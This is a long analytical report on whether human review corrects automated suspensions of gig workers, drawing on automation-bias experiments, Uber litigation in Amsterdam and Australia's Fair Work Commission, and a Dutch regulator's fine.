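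Democracies assume that office-holders may be incompetent or self-interested, and limit them with elections, courts and divided powers. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes treating overseers of AI with the same distrust. Institutions should have to justify their oversight arrangements, preferably by testing whether the overseers can do the job. They should also rotate auditors, let groups decide, divide powers between bodies, give affected people a way to complain, and work transparently. Some of these measures conflict. Rotation makes it harder for a company to capture its auditor, but it also removes auditors who have learned how the system works. Two people are almost always too few to gain much accuracy from pooling their judgements. Laux writes mainly about public bodies, but Washington State's deactivation panel, with its neutral member and binding decisions, fits the proposal better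 than any review by a platform's own staff.

### Reasons for review besides accuracy

A reviewer who corrects few errors may still be worth having. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, as well as non-discrimination. Green also acknowledges that people find evaluation by algorithms dehumanising, and that justice in an individual case requires human judgement where ethics and context matter. On this view, Samira should be able to explain herself to someone who can understand what a broken scooter means for a courier, even if software would judge such cases more accurately on average.

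But a hearing can also pacify people. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more after learning that a human was involved. If that human cannot change anything, the trust is misplaced. Samira may value the conversation less when she learns that the reviewer had no power to restore her account. The argument from dignity therefore still depends on the reviewer's authority, though less on their skill.

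Review could also deter careless automation if it makes mistakes expensive enough. If 400 wrongly suspended couriers appeal and each appeal takes 20 minutes, the company pays for about 133 hours of work, or some €3,300 at €25 an hour. That is unlikely to make it rebuild its fraud detector. If 160 of those couriers win and each receives €1,500 in lost earnings, the company pays them €240,000. Most of the deterrent in this example comes from back pay, and a bare right to human intervention, such as the one in Article 22, adds little.

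### A simple model of what review corrects

The number of couriers who win depends on more than the reviewer. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers:

share of wrong decisions corrected = chance of appeal × chance the reviewer detects the error × chance the reviewer can and does reverse it

Suppose an app wrongly suspends 1,000 couriers. If 40% appeal, the reviewer detects the error in half of those appeals, and the reviewer reverses 80% of the errors detected, then review corrects 160 of the 1,000 suspensions (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16) and leaves 840 in place.

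Because the factors multiply, a low one limits what the others can achieve. A flawless reviewer with complete authority would correct only 400 decisions, since the other 600 couriers never appealed. If 80% of all the couriers appealed to the original, mediocre reviewer, 320 would get their accounts back.

The legal duties act on different factors:

| Legal duty | Factor it should raise | How it should work |
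|---|---|---|
| Written reasons and access to records | Appeal and detection | The worker learns what to contest and which evidence to send |
| Help from a union or other representative | Appeal | The worker does not have to manage the process alone |
| A discussion or a chance to respond | Detection | The reviewer hears facts that the company's data lack |
| Competent and trained overseers | Detection | The reviewer knows how the system tends to fail |
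| Authority to override, and protection for using it | Reversal | The reviewer can act on a doubt without asking permission or fearing for their job |
| A binding decision by a tribunal or panel | Reversal | The company cannot ignore the result |
| Audits and periodic evaluations | None of the three | They should reduce the number of wrong decisions in the first place |

The model simplifies in two ways that matter later. It assumes the factors are independent, although couriers with good evidence are probably more likely to appeal. It also leaves out cases where a reviewer mistakenly reinstates a courier who really was lending out an account.

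Sign-off removes the first factor, because a person sees every case. If a checker detects only 20% of the errors before suspension and stops 80% of those, the share is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the same 160 couriers, and none of them loses a day's income. This is a strong argument for sign-off, but it requires that a person with only the company's information can detect at least a fifth of the errors. Experiments give some idea of how people behave in that position.

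### Professionals in Italy and Germany

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people who make such decisions for a living. They first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted performance. The "generic" version took gender and nationality into account and came to favour men strongly and Germans somewhat, while the "fair" version left out both characteristics.

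Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which applicant in each pair to hire or lend to. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 saw advice from the fair version and 477 saw advice from the generic one. The advice came with an explanation of how each characteristic had raised or lowered the applicant's grade. The researchers also warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well.

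The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair software than the generic, discriminatory version. Even when the software graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice still changed the overall result. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair version, that tendency disappeared, and with the generic version it turned into discrimination against women. The generic version also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair version did not reduce bias over nationality. The professionals' own stated preferences influenced their choices to the same degree whether they had fair advice, generic advice or none.

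Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic software, and EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, adds that oversight may even perpetuate it. This is true in that biased advice made human choices more biased against women. But judging a law that adds a person to an automated process requires a different comparison, between the software alone and the software with a person. Alone, the generic version would have chosen the candidate it recommended every time. The professionals chose that candidate only a little more than half the time, so their involvement presumably made the decisions a good deal less biased. It also made them less accurate, since most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

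The payment scheme recreated a real conflict of interest. The generic version predicted performance better than the fair one, at least on the data used to build it, so a professional who cared only about the money had a reason to accept its discrimination. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said that at work they saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), calls for such guidance and for monitoring of the combined results of people and software.

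The task still only loosely resembled real hiring. The job was doing sums for five minutes, the professionals in the hiring part earned about €6 on average, and some participants questioned the list of characteristics and the software's ability to rate an interview.

### Biased résumé advice at the University of Washington

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found far more deference. The researchers analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), all matched for quality. The fifth was unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other, so their choice showed which group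 they favoured.

The first round had no AI advice. The other three, in random order, contained simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked such résumés. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, the results were:

| AI advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant favoured them |
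|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs. Even participants who later rated the advice as poor had often followed it.

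The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. If reviewers in those organizations mirrored AI bias as the study's participants did, their review would remove very little of it.

That step needs care because the four serious candidates were equally good. A participant who used the advice as a tie-breaker lost nothing in quality and made no mistake that a closer reading of the résumés would have revealed. The injustice lies in the pattern across many rounds, which someone who sees one shortlist at a time can hardly detect. The experiment is therefore better evidence for system oversight than for the claim that reviewers miss plain errors of fact. Samira's case contains such an error, because whether her scooter broke down is a matter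 of fact.

In another respect, the experiment may make human reviewers look better than they would in practice. Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%, because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate. That is sensible for a study of attentive people, but in an office the decisions of inattentive reviewers count too.

The gap between the two experiments probably has several causes. The European participants were professionals, stated their own preferences before choosing, received a warning about bias and compared applicants who really differed. The Americans mostly had little or no experience of hiring, worked under time pressure and saw no obvious differences between the candidates. The figures also measure different things. The 55% is the share of choices that matched the software's recommendation and the 90% is the chance of favouring one racial group,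 so neither is a general rate at which people follow automated recommendations.

### Whether explanations, training or accountability help

Everyone who received advice in the European experiment also received an explanation, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. But even with explanations and a warning, discriminatory advice influenced people as much as fair advice did. In earlier experiments that Green reviews, explanations did not help people use predictions better, and they sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

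These findings are about explanations given to the person who checks the decision, and are much weaker evidence about explanations given to the worker. An employee who reads "long stops near home" while checking a decision may find the accusation more convincing, whereas Samira can answer it. The evidence therefore casts more doubt on the hope that a well-designed screen will make overseers sceptical than on the duty to give workers reasons.

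The evidence on training is mixed. Sterz and colleagues report that people who practise on faulty outputs can get better at recognising them, while Green cites evidence that training reduces automation bias but cannot eliminate it. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before screening résumés. Choices that went against common stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the effect may be due to chance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Training does not remove constraints such as having only 30 seconds to review each case.

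Accountability can make human oversight better or worse. Sterz and colleagues expect overseers who have to justify their conduct to pay more attention. But if employees must file a report only when they override the system, agreeing is easier, and someone with a doubt they can't put into words may let a suspension stand. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green lists such rules among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests reviewing agreements as well as disagreements, which would at least remove the disadvantage of disagreeing.

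The most promising change is to have people decide before they see the machine's advice. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions, and Sterz and colleagues note that it partly counteracts people's tendency to follow the machine's answer, although people accept the system less. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which online workers first classified an image themselves and then saw a recommendation from a model with 85% accuracy. This design shows how often each worker changes their mind. A platform that used it would create the record that courts need to decide whether a human really influenced the result. The same record would let managers see who disagrees with the system most, and employees who know that may adjust their answers to please their managers.

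This method is harder to apply to suspensions than to images or résumés. An employee in a fraud team sees Samira's account because software flagged it, so the employee already knows the software's recommendation. To get an independent judgement, the company would have to mix flagged accounts with ordinary ones and hide which was which. It would have to pay people to examine couriers whom nobody suspects, but it would also learn how often the team suspends innocent ones.

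### Where human checking did help

Sterz and colleagues cite some studies in which operators successfully identified errors by automated systems. They also cite a method that gives people a narrower task. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the set has only one answer, the software decides. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and for certain tasks this produced more accurate decisions. At a delivery app, a set containing only "lends out account" might lead to automatic action, while a set containing "lends out account" and "vehicle breakdown" would go to an employee, who could telephone the courier. The employee would then see fewer cases and would know what to find out. Under the European Union directive, however, a person would still have to make any decision to suspend, even when the set has only one answer.

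Researchers who compared ways of finding job candidates found that human recruiters produced lists that were fairer to women and men than those of an AI system alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first looked at the system's suggestions and then searched by hand. This seems to conflict with the advice to decide first. Perhaps the manual search mattered more than the order, because it brought in candidates whom the software had not suggested. The Allegheny staff may likewise have succeeded because they knew things about a family that the score left out. If so, people contribute more by bringing new information to a decision than by reviewing the information the machine has already used.

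### What experiments leave out

Both hiring experiments concern only the model's second factor, detection, and only at sign-off. Nobody had to appeal, and the participants' choices were final, so no supervisor could refuse to carry out a reversal. The experiments therefore provide no figure to replace the invented 0.5 for a reviewer who hears an appeal.

Experiments can separate the effect of automated advice from other influences, which records from a real workplace seldom can. Researchers can also check decisions against facts that employers lack. Gaudeul and colleagues, for example, knew how many sums each applicant had completed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that scores recorded job interviews, and defines the risk as judging applicants to be less suitable than they are. An employer using such software can compare the score with later performance only for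 the applicants it hired.

Real workloads probably make checking worse. Sterz and colleagues cite research on "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a system because nothing has gone wrong for some time. Participants in the résumé experiment had no time to form that habit, because it took about 25 minutes and contained biased advice in two of its four rounds. By contrast, if 5% of Foodinho's roughly 165 daily blocks and deactivations were wrong, an employee who approved all of them would be right about 157 times a day. People can also come to rely on a system less over time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later moved back towards their old practice.

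The worker's absence probably has the opposite effect. No rejected applicant in either experiment wrote to say that the software had misread a qualification or confused two people with the same name. Such a message shows the reviewer where to look and may include a document that settles the matter. An experiment could test this by giving all reviewers the company's file and half of them the courier's statement as well. The difference in errors detected would show how much a worker's right to respond adds to a second review by an employee.

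## What courts and tribunals found when they examined human review

Litigation can show what a company's reviewers did when a worker lost an account, whereas experiments show only how people check software in general. A company that relies on human review may have to prove that it took place, and the worker's lawyers can ask what the reviewers saw, whom they spoke to and what the company let them consider. Judges in Amsterdam and members of Australia's Fair Work Commission have examined the work of Uber's reviewers in this way. In the leading case in each country, the first decision-maker accepted Uber's process, but an appeal body rejected it after looking more closely at what the reviewers had done.

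### The reviewers in Kraków

In February 2021 Uber lost a case about automated dismissals without any court examining the work of its human reviewers. The App Drivers & Couriers Union, a British union, had sued on behalf of six drivers. It brought the case in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber did not appear, so the District Court gave a default judgment, which largely accepts a claim because nobody has contested it. ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) quotes the judgment as saying the dismissals were "based solely on automated processing". Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that the court gave Uber a week to take the drivers back.

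Abdifatah Abdalla, one of the six, lost his Uber account after the app detected two attempts to sign in from different places. Uber accused him of sharing the account but, he says, provided no evidence. A month later London's transport authority revoked his private hire licence, so he could not drive for Uber's competitors Kapten and Bolt either. An order that binds only Uber does not restore that licence.

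Uber did defend a separate case brought by other drivers it had removed for alleged fraud. It argued that Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions by software alone, did not apply because members of its Risk team in Kraków investigated by hand whenever the software flagged possible fraud. In March 2021 the District Court accepted this argument and held that people had made the decisions to remove the drivers permanently. The software alone had imposed the temporary blocks that came first, but the court did not think a temporary block affected a driver seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

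On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding about the reviewers. Fountain Court Chambers, a London barristers' chambers with a lawyer who advised the drivers' side, reports that the court saw the reviews as little more than "a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and the drivers had rights under Article 22.

Both courts heard much the same account about Kraków. The District Court accepted a description of the procedure, but the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the procedure could change a result. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) summarises the judgment as finding that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and had not heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Risk team had contacted a driver after the first warning and block and used the conversation to decide whether to make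 the removal permanent.

Uber could easily have produced such a figure if the conversations had taken place. To defend its reviewers, it could have shown, for example, that they investigated 1,000 drivers in a year, spoke to 600 and cleared 150. The court inferred from the absence of such figures that the review was a formality. That inference is reasonable because Uber otherwise keeps detailed records, but the finding is still that Uber failed to prove its case. The Kraków staff may have studied the trip data carefully without telephoning anyone. The court also did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud.

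The same day's judgments also covered Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers complained of automated fines as well as dismissals. Both companies wanted to keep their fraud detection methods secret, which the court held was disproportionate when weighed against the harm of an unexplained dismissal. It ordered Uber to give the removed drivers the personal data behind the decisions, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used. WageIndicator reports that in a companion ruling on pricing, ratings and the matching of drivers to passengers, the court gave Uber one month to hand over data or face a penalty. The court also held that PDF files were not good enough where the law entitles drivers to machine-readable data.

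Later in 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not fully complied in the dismissal case and that it had built up €584,000 in penalties, which under Dutch law go to the people who won the order. The contested litigation gave the drivers a right to information, and to penalty payments because Uber provided it late or incompletely. The Court of Appeal's order did not restore their accounts, and nobody cleared them of fraud. For a driver who wanted to work again, the default judgment was more useful on paper than the far better reasoned judgment of 2023, because it ordered reinstatement.

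### Reviewers who could consider only five things

Umair Ayyub began driving passengers for Uber in Canberra in 2018 and completed more than 18,000 trips before moving to Uber Eats. He then made over 5,856 deliveries without a recorded complaint about a defective order. In July 2025 Uber removed him because too few of the people who rated him had given him a thumbs-up. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that a Full Bench of the Fair Work Commission, a panel of three members, rejected Uber's decision on 10 April 2026.

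In late 2024, Uber began requiring couriers to keep a satisfaction rating of at least 85%. It did not tell Ayyub about this threshold until 21 February 2025, and it then judged him partly on ratings from before that date. Customers and merchants had rated only 7.2% of all deliveries. In the last 100 rated trips before his preliminary deactivation notice, Ayyub had 20 negative ratings, nine of them without explanation. One merchant cited "no delivery bag", but Ayyub's testimony that he always used one was unchallenged.

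If his customers left ratings as often as customers in general, those 100 ratings came from about 1,390 deliveries, and the 20 complaints concern 1.4% of those deliveries. People who rate a delivery may well be unusually annoyed or pleased, so a score of 80% is weak evidence of how the other 1,290 customers felt.

Uber also applied the threshold in a way it never disclosed. It combined a running score, counted from the date of an "educational" message, with a separate requirement of 85% over the last ten rated trips. Since 85% of ten is 8.5, a courier needs at least nine positive ratings to meet that requirement. A courier with a 90% chance of a positive rating on each trip would still miss it about 26% of the time, assuming the ratings are independent. Ayyub's rating for the period after his final warning was 85.7%, just above the threshold he had been warned about, but older ratings kept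 his running score below it.

The Commission found that the process was automated through to the preliminary notice, and that "no human is involved in any decision-making in respect of the process". A team in the Philippines or India then read Ayyub's response, but could take only five prescribed matters into account. Ayyub had written about the lack of parking in Canberra, the traffic, and the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings. None of these was among the five, so the reviewers had to disregard them.

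In the Amsterdam case, Uber could not show that its staff had engaged with the drivers. In Ayyub's case, staff had read the response, but under Uber's instructions most of it could not affect the decision, so a more diligent employee would have reached the same result. The model of review set out earlier multiplies the chances of appeal, detection and reversal. In that model, a worker whose explanation falls outside the permitted list has almost no chance of reversal, however good the reviewer's judgement is.

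The Full Bench held that the Deactivation Code requires human judgement, even though it assigns the decision to "the operator" and not to a person. The Bench reasoned that the operator must weigh the relevant considerations, which is "a judgment which would need to be made by a human actor". Someone allowed to look at only five considerations cannot weigh all the relevant ones if the worker has raised a sixth. The Bench called Uber's approach "illogical and arbitrary", according to a *Guardian* report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making*.

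The Bench also found procedural breaches. Uber told Ayyub in its warnings that he could get support from "a person", but the Code required it to mention a union delegate or employee. Uber decided to remove him on 3 June but didn't tell him until 8 July, though its system had sent every earlier message promptly. The Bench ordered Uber to reactivate him and told the parties to work out his lost pay between them. By then he had been off the platform for nine months. HRD concludes from the ruling that, among other obligations, a human with real authority must consider the worker's response. It does not list a ban on automated warnings, so a company can probably still let software start the process.

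### Why he won where others had lost

Two earlier applicants, who represented themselves, had challenged the same 85% threshold, and the Commission had found it reasonable. Ayyub also lost before a single member of the Commission in January 2026, but the Full Bench overturned that decision. He had the support of the Transport Workers' Union (TWU) and a barrister, and HRD reports that this let the Bench examine questions that nobody had raised before.

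The facts that decided the case help explain the difference. A courier who thinks his rating is unfair will usually talk about the customers who gave it. He is less likely to ask what share of deliveries receive ratings, how Uber combines old and new scores, or what instructions the reviewers in Manila follow, because the app does not show him any of this. A lawyer knows to ask, and in this case the answers shifted the dispute from one man's ratings to the procedure.

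Representation is not the whole explanation, because unions choose whom to represent. If the TWU backs the workers with the best evidence, its members will win more often even if its lawyers make no difference. The rating cases are better evidence than a comparison of win rates would be, because the same company applied the same threshold to all three couriers. But Ayyub's long record and recent rating above 85% may have made him a stronger applicant than the other two.

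### Reactivated before the ruling

A company that expects to lose can restore the worker's account and argue there is nothing left to decide. Uber tried this in *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), the first case the TWU took to a hearing at the Fair Work Commission under the new law. According to the decision, Hotak picked up three passengers in Adelaide late one evening in March 2025. He reported to Uber that they assaulted him from behind after he told them to stop using drugs in his car and get out. A passenger reported that Hotak had threatened them with a baseball bat. He denied having any weapon, called the emergency number and gave his version of events at a police station.

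Uber suspended him that day. It took further details from him by telephone, sent a preliminary notice, received his written answer within hours and removed him on 8 April. He had driven for Uber for about four and a half years, completed more than 6,000 trips and had a rating of 4.99 out of 5. On 19 May, just before its reply to the Commission was due, Uber restored his account.

Uber called no witnesses at the hearing. It accepted that it could not show the deactivation was fair, and conceded that it had breached the Code by not making a representative available when Hotak asked for a discussion. It argued in its defence that a worker who has his account back is no longer "deactivated", so the Commission could no longer order anything, including lost pay.

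In September 2025, the Full Bench rejected Uber's argument that a worker who regains access loses the right to a remedy. It relied partly on the wording of the statute, which exempts certain suspensions of up to seven business days. Under Uber's reading, that exemption would have no purpose, because nobody could challenge a short suspension once it had ended. The Bench also said this reading would encourage "tactical reinstatements to avoid scrutiny or accountability". A company could remove a worker, wait to see whether he sued, let him prepare his case for months, and restore the account the day before the ruling without consequence.

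The Bench confirmed that Hotak could log in and ordered Uber to treat the eight weeks of his absence as time worked. Otherwise, a worker who returns from a suspension might have to complete the six qualifying months again, and the company could remove him the following week without having to justify it. The Bench left the parties to calculate the sum Hotak had lost. They must take what he would have earned on the platform, then subtract any income he earned only because he was off it and any expenses he saved. The law does not allow further compensation, such as for distress.

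Uber learned from the ruling, but the visible change was in the letter it sent when it restored an account. The driver in *Tanzeel Ur Rehman v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), a Fair Work Commission case, lost his account in December 2025 for supposedly failing a background check. Uber restored it in February, before the hearing, and chose not to argue that the deactivation had been fair. Its letter promised him the same terms as before and counted his absence as time worked, in language that closely followed the Hotak order. Uber then argued that it had already done everything the Commission could order.

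On the evidence, the Commission member did not regard this as a tactical manoeuvre, but made the order anyway because Rehman could not enforce a message in the same way as an order. Uber had offered him A$5,500 to sign a settlement and withdraw. He asked for A$15,000. The Commission awarded him A$7,096.96, which was nine and a half weeks at his average earnings over the last twelve weeks, about A$747 a week. Rehman represented himself, so an unrepresented worker can win, at least against a company that does not defend its decision.

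### How the Australian cases divide

The Australian statute makes procedure decisive in most of these disputes. A company that followed the Deactivation Code needs only reasonable grounds for believing that it had a valid reason. If the company breached the Code, the Commission decides for itself whether the worker did what the complaint alleges, and the company must prove the conduct on the balance of probabilities, as the Full Bench explained in Hotak. A complaint that is sufficient for a company that gave proper notice may therefore not be enough for one that didn't.

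The table sorts eighteen cases against Uber from 2025 and 2026 by the reason for the deactivation. They come from the Fair Work Commission's decisions, the legal and trade press, and FairWorkMate, a website that publishes short summaries of decisions. Two of the Commission's decisions, *Anwar Kareem Al Hussein v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) and *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), concern alleged sexual misconduct. The dismissals include the case of a driver whom two passengers accused of demanding payment outside the app, in FairWorkMate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026), and that of a driver who had three complaints about his driving, also on FairWorkMate. The list is incomplete, so the totals are not a success rate.

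| Reason for deactivation | Worker won | Worker lost | What decided the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged sexual misconduct | 3 | 0 | Uber breached the Code; in two cases the Commission also found serious misconduct unproven |
| Alleged threat with a weapon (Hotak) | 1 | 0 | Uber conceded a breach and called no witnesses |
| Driving, rudeness or a mixture of complaints | 3 | 2 | Mostly whether Uber had disclosed and investigated the complaints properly |
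| Demanding payment outside the app | 0 | 1 | Dismissed after complaints from two passengers |
| Low customer ratings | 1 | 2 | Ayyub won on undisclosed standards and restricted review; the Commission had earlier found the threshold reasonable |
| Failed background check (Rehman) | 1 | 0 | Uber did not contest unfairness |
| Any reason, but the case never reached the merits | 0 | 4 | Late applications, missed deadlines, or a deactivation before the law began |
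| **Total** | **9** | **9** | |

In at least seven of the nine cases that workers won, the Commission found a breach of the Code. Its findings about what the worker had done often rested on less evidence. For example, it accepted Hotak's denial because he gave direct evidence and Uber did not challenge it. The decision might have been harder if a passenger who was in the car that night had also given evidence.

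A driver named Anwar lost his case, although the evidence against him was not obviously stronger than in some of the cases that drivers won. Four passengers had complained that he was rude and aggressive, and one complaint involved suggestive remarks to two young women. According to FairWorkMate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), the Commission found it sufficient that Uber had issued warnings and notices and had considered his responses before deciding. A Full Bench refused him permission to appeal, and the Federal Court dismissed his challenge to that refusal, as Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026) reported on 30 November. Uber can therefore comply with the Code, and when it follows the proper steps to remove a worker, no tribunal may ever examine whether the complaints were true.

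### Passenger safety and untested complaints

Uber and others object that the law now puts dangerous drivers back on the road. Information Age's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* reports concern that drivers accused of serious misconduct are regaining access because the Commission finds Uber's handling of complaints inadequate. Uber has often not asked the passenger for further evidence or a detailed statement. It has argued that it sometimes does not ask because it wants to avoid retraumatising the passenger.

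A woman who reports that a driver touched her may be willing to fill in a form on her phone but unwilling to face him at a hearing, and her reluctance is not evidence that she invented the complaint. *Uber driver reinstated after dismissal over alleged on-the-job masturbation* (Robbie, 2025) describes a Melbourne driver of almost ten years' standing who got his account back after the Commission found that Uber had neither proved serious misconduct nor met the Code's standards. The Commission lacked sufficient evidence of misconduct, so its decision cannot settle whether the passenger was telling the truth. If she was, the ruling put other passengers at risk, and if she was not, Uber had ended a man's livelihood over something he did not do.

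The reinstatement that Information Age reports also shows why the Commission distrusts Uber's own reviews. According to that account, as it appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fair Work Ombudsman finds Uber's notices prior to workers' deactivation vague*, Uber once told the driver that a matter was resolved and he could keep working. It later blocked him over a complaint of "non-consensual touching", and after he denied it, said it had carried out a review and reactivated him. The Commission saw no evidence of what that review had involved. When Uber finally removed him after a further complaint, its notice referred to earlier reports of "multiple instances of discrimination". A proper inquiry would have served both the passengers and the driver. If the touching complaint was true, the review had sent him back to work with passengers, and if it was false, Uber's vague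 later notice gave him little to answer.

*Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) describes a September 2026 dispute between Uber and a driver it had removed. Over four months, three passengers had accused him of speeding while using his phone, and one said he was texting and using YouTube while he swerved and hit potholes. Uber said its records showed him driving at 93 km/h in a 60 zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone. The driver denied everything, pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips and suggested the passengers had been drunk. Commissioner Stephen Crawford ordered Uber to take him back. The passengers had not testified, Uber had told the driver too little about the complaints for him to answer them properly, and Crawford did not think Uber had supplied enough raw driving data to support its figures.

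Uber appealed, objecting that Crawford had judged the driver's credibility without hearing the evidence live, disregarded the danger of revealing who had complained, and played down the danger to passengers. Its head of safety called for a change in the law so that platforms can act on "patterns of concerning behaviour". The TWU's national secretary, Michael Kaine, replied that Uber should invest in human-led processes and that the company had contradicted itself about its own data.

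Uber has a point that a pattern of complaints is evidence against a driver, but the pattern alone doesn't justify removing him. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one passenger in 2,000 makes a false complaint and a driver completes 600 trips in four months. He can expect 0.3 false complaints, and the chance of three or more is about 0.36%, so three complaints are good evidence that something is wrong. But if 20,000 drivers work at that rate, about 72 of them will collect at least three false complaints in any four months through bad luck alone. A rule that removed every driver after three complaints would remove those 72 along with the dangerous ones. Drivers who work late on Saturdays, when more passengers are drunk, would probably be over-represented among them. The pattern does justify an investigation, and Uber can investigate some complaints without needing a passenger to come forward.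 A complete location trace with times, for example, would have tested the accusation of speeding without naming anyone, and Uber's failure to provide one was part of the reason for the outcome of the case.

The Commission can also keep a driver away from passengers without cutting off his income while a dispute continues. In another case involving the alleged touching of a passenger, FairWorkMate's *Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd v the Applicant* reports that the Commission suspended a reactivation order until it could hear Uber's appeal, on condition that Uber paid the driver in the meantime. The driver keeps his livelihood until the facts are established, and the cost gives the platform a reason to investigate quickly.

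Uber also faces pressure from passengers. *Uber hits a speed bump over alleged mistreatment of female passengers* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the law firm Slater and Gordon is investigating a possible class action over the company's response to passengers who reported sexual assault and harassment by drivers. Because Uber may have to pay whether it keeps or removes a driver, it needs to find out what happened. Removing drivers quickly on a bare complaint protects it against passengers' claims but exposes it to drivers' claims, and the Code was meant to change the incentive to do so. Nobody has published what reinstated drivers did next, so it is hard to say whether the Code has also put dangerous drivers back on the road. In August 2026, *Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints* (McNamara, 2026) reported the reinstatement of a driver with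 more than fifteen complaints. If even a third of them were true, Uber's failure to follow the procedure harmed passengers more than it harmed him.

### Which disputes reach a decision

Uber has tens of thousands of drivers in Australia, and by April 2026 dozens had brought claims, according to a *Guardian* report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Many disputes end without a written decision. According to TWU (2025), the union had pressed outside the Commission for dozens of workers to be reactivated before Hotak's case became its first to reach a hearing. Kaine writes in a trade press column that unrepresented workers had failed at the Commission where Hotak succeeded.

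Workers can lose before the Commission considers the deactivation. They have 21 days to apply. One courier first filed the wrong kind of claim, for unfair dismissal, and filed the right one 106 days after his deactivation. The Commission refused to extend the deadline, according to FairWorkMate's *Application by Ahsan Sohail* (2026), and FairWorkMate lists a similar refusal. Another driver missed case conferences and filing dates while, he said, he was in Ethiopia for a family emergency, and FairWorkMate reports that a Full Bench refused to reopen his case. A fourth worker had lost his account in 2020, before the law existed, according to FairWorkMate. The Hotak decision notes that most applicants represent themselves. Anwar did so with the help of a large language model, and the Federal Court attributed the misconceptions in his argument to the model. The court ordered him to pay Uber's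 costs.

The nine wins and nine losses are therefore a poor guide to how often Uber is wrong. Uber can settle the cases it expects to lose, which keeps some of its clearest mistakes out of the published record. The union can pick the workers it expects to win. Journalists would rather cover the reinstatement of a driver accused of a sexual offence than the case of a courier who missed a deadline, and several of the wins in the table are known mainly through the press. These selection effects bias the count in different directions, and the decisions do not show which is larger.

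The Amsterdam and Australian rulings are much better evidence about how reviews work than about how often a proper review would change the outcome. In the Amsterdam litigation, Uber's reviewers could not show that they had heard a driver, and in Australia they could not act on most of what a courier told them. Uber applied both procedures to many people, so the defects very probably affected workers who never sued. A tribunal seldom has to determine how many of those workers would have kept their accounts after a proper review. Rehman got back his account and his record of service, and was awarded A$7,096.96. Because Uber did not defend the deactivation, the Commission never had to find out what had gone wrong with his background check, or whether anyone else had lost work because of the same fault.

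## What regulators' investigations and compliance audits found

A tribunal examines the case of the worker who applied to it, but a data protection authority can investigate a company even if no worker has complained. It can send inspectors to the company's offices, watch staff log in to the system and ask how many accounts the company closed last year. Authorities in the Netherlands and Italy have used such powers against Uber and Glovo. New York City chose a cheaper method for its law on automated hiring tools. It relied on employers to publish their own audits, and state auditors later examined how well the city had checked them.

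### The fine on Uber

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, mainly because its software had suspended and removed drivers without human involvement. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

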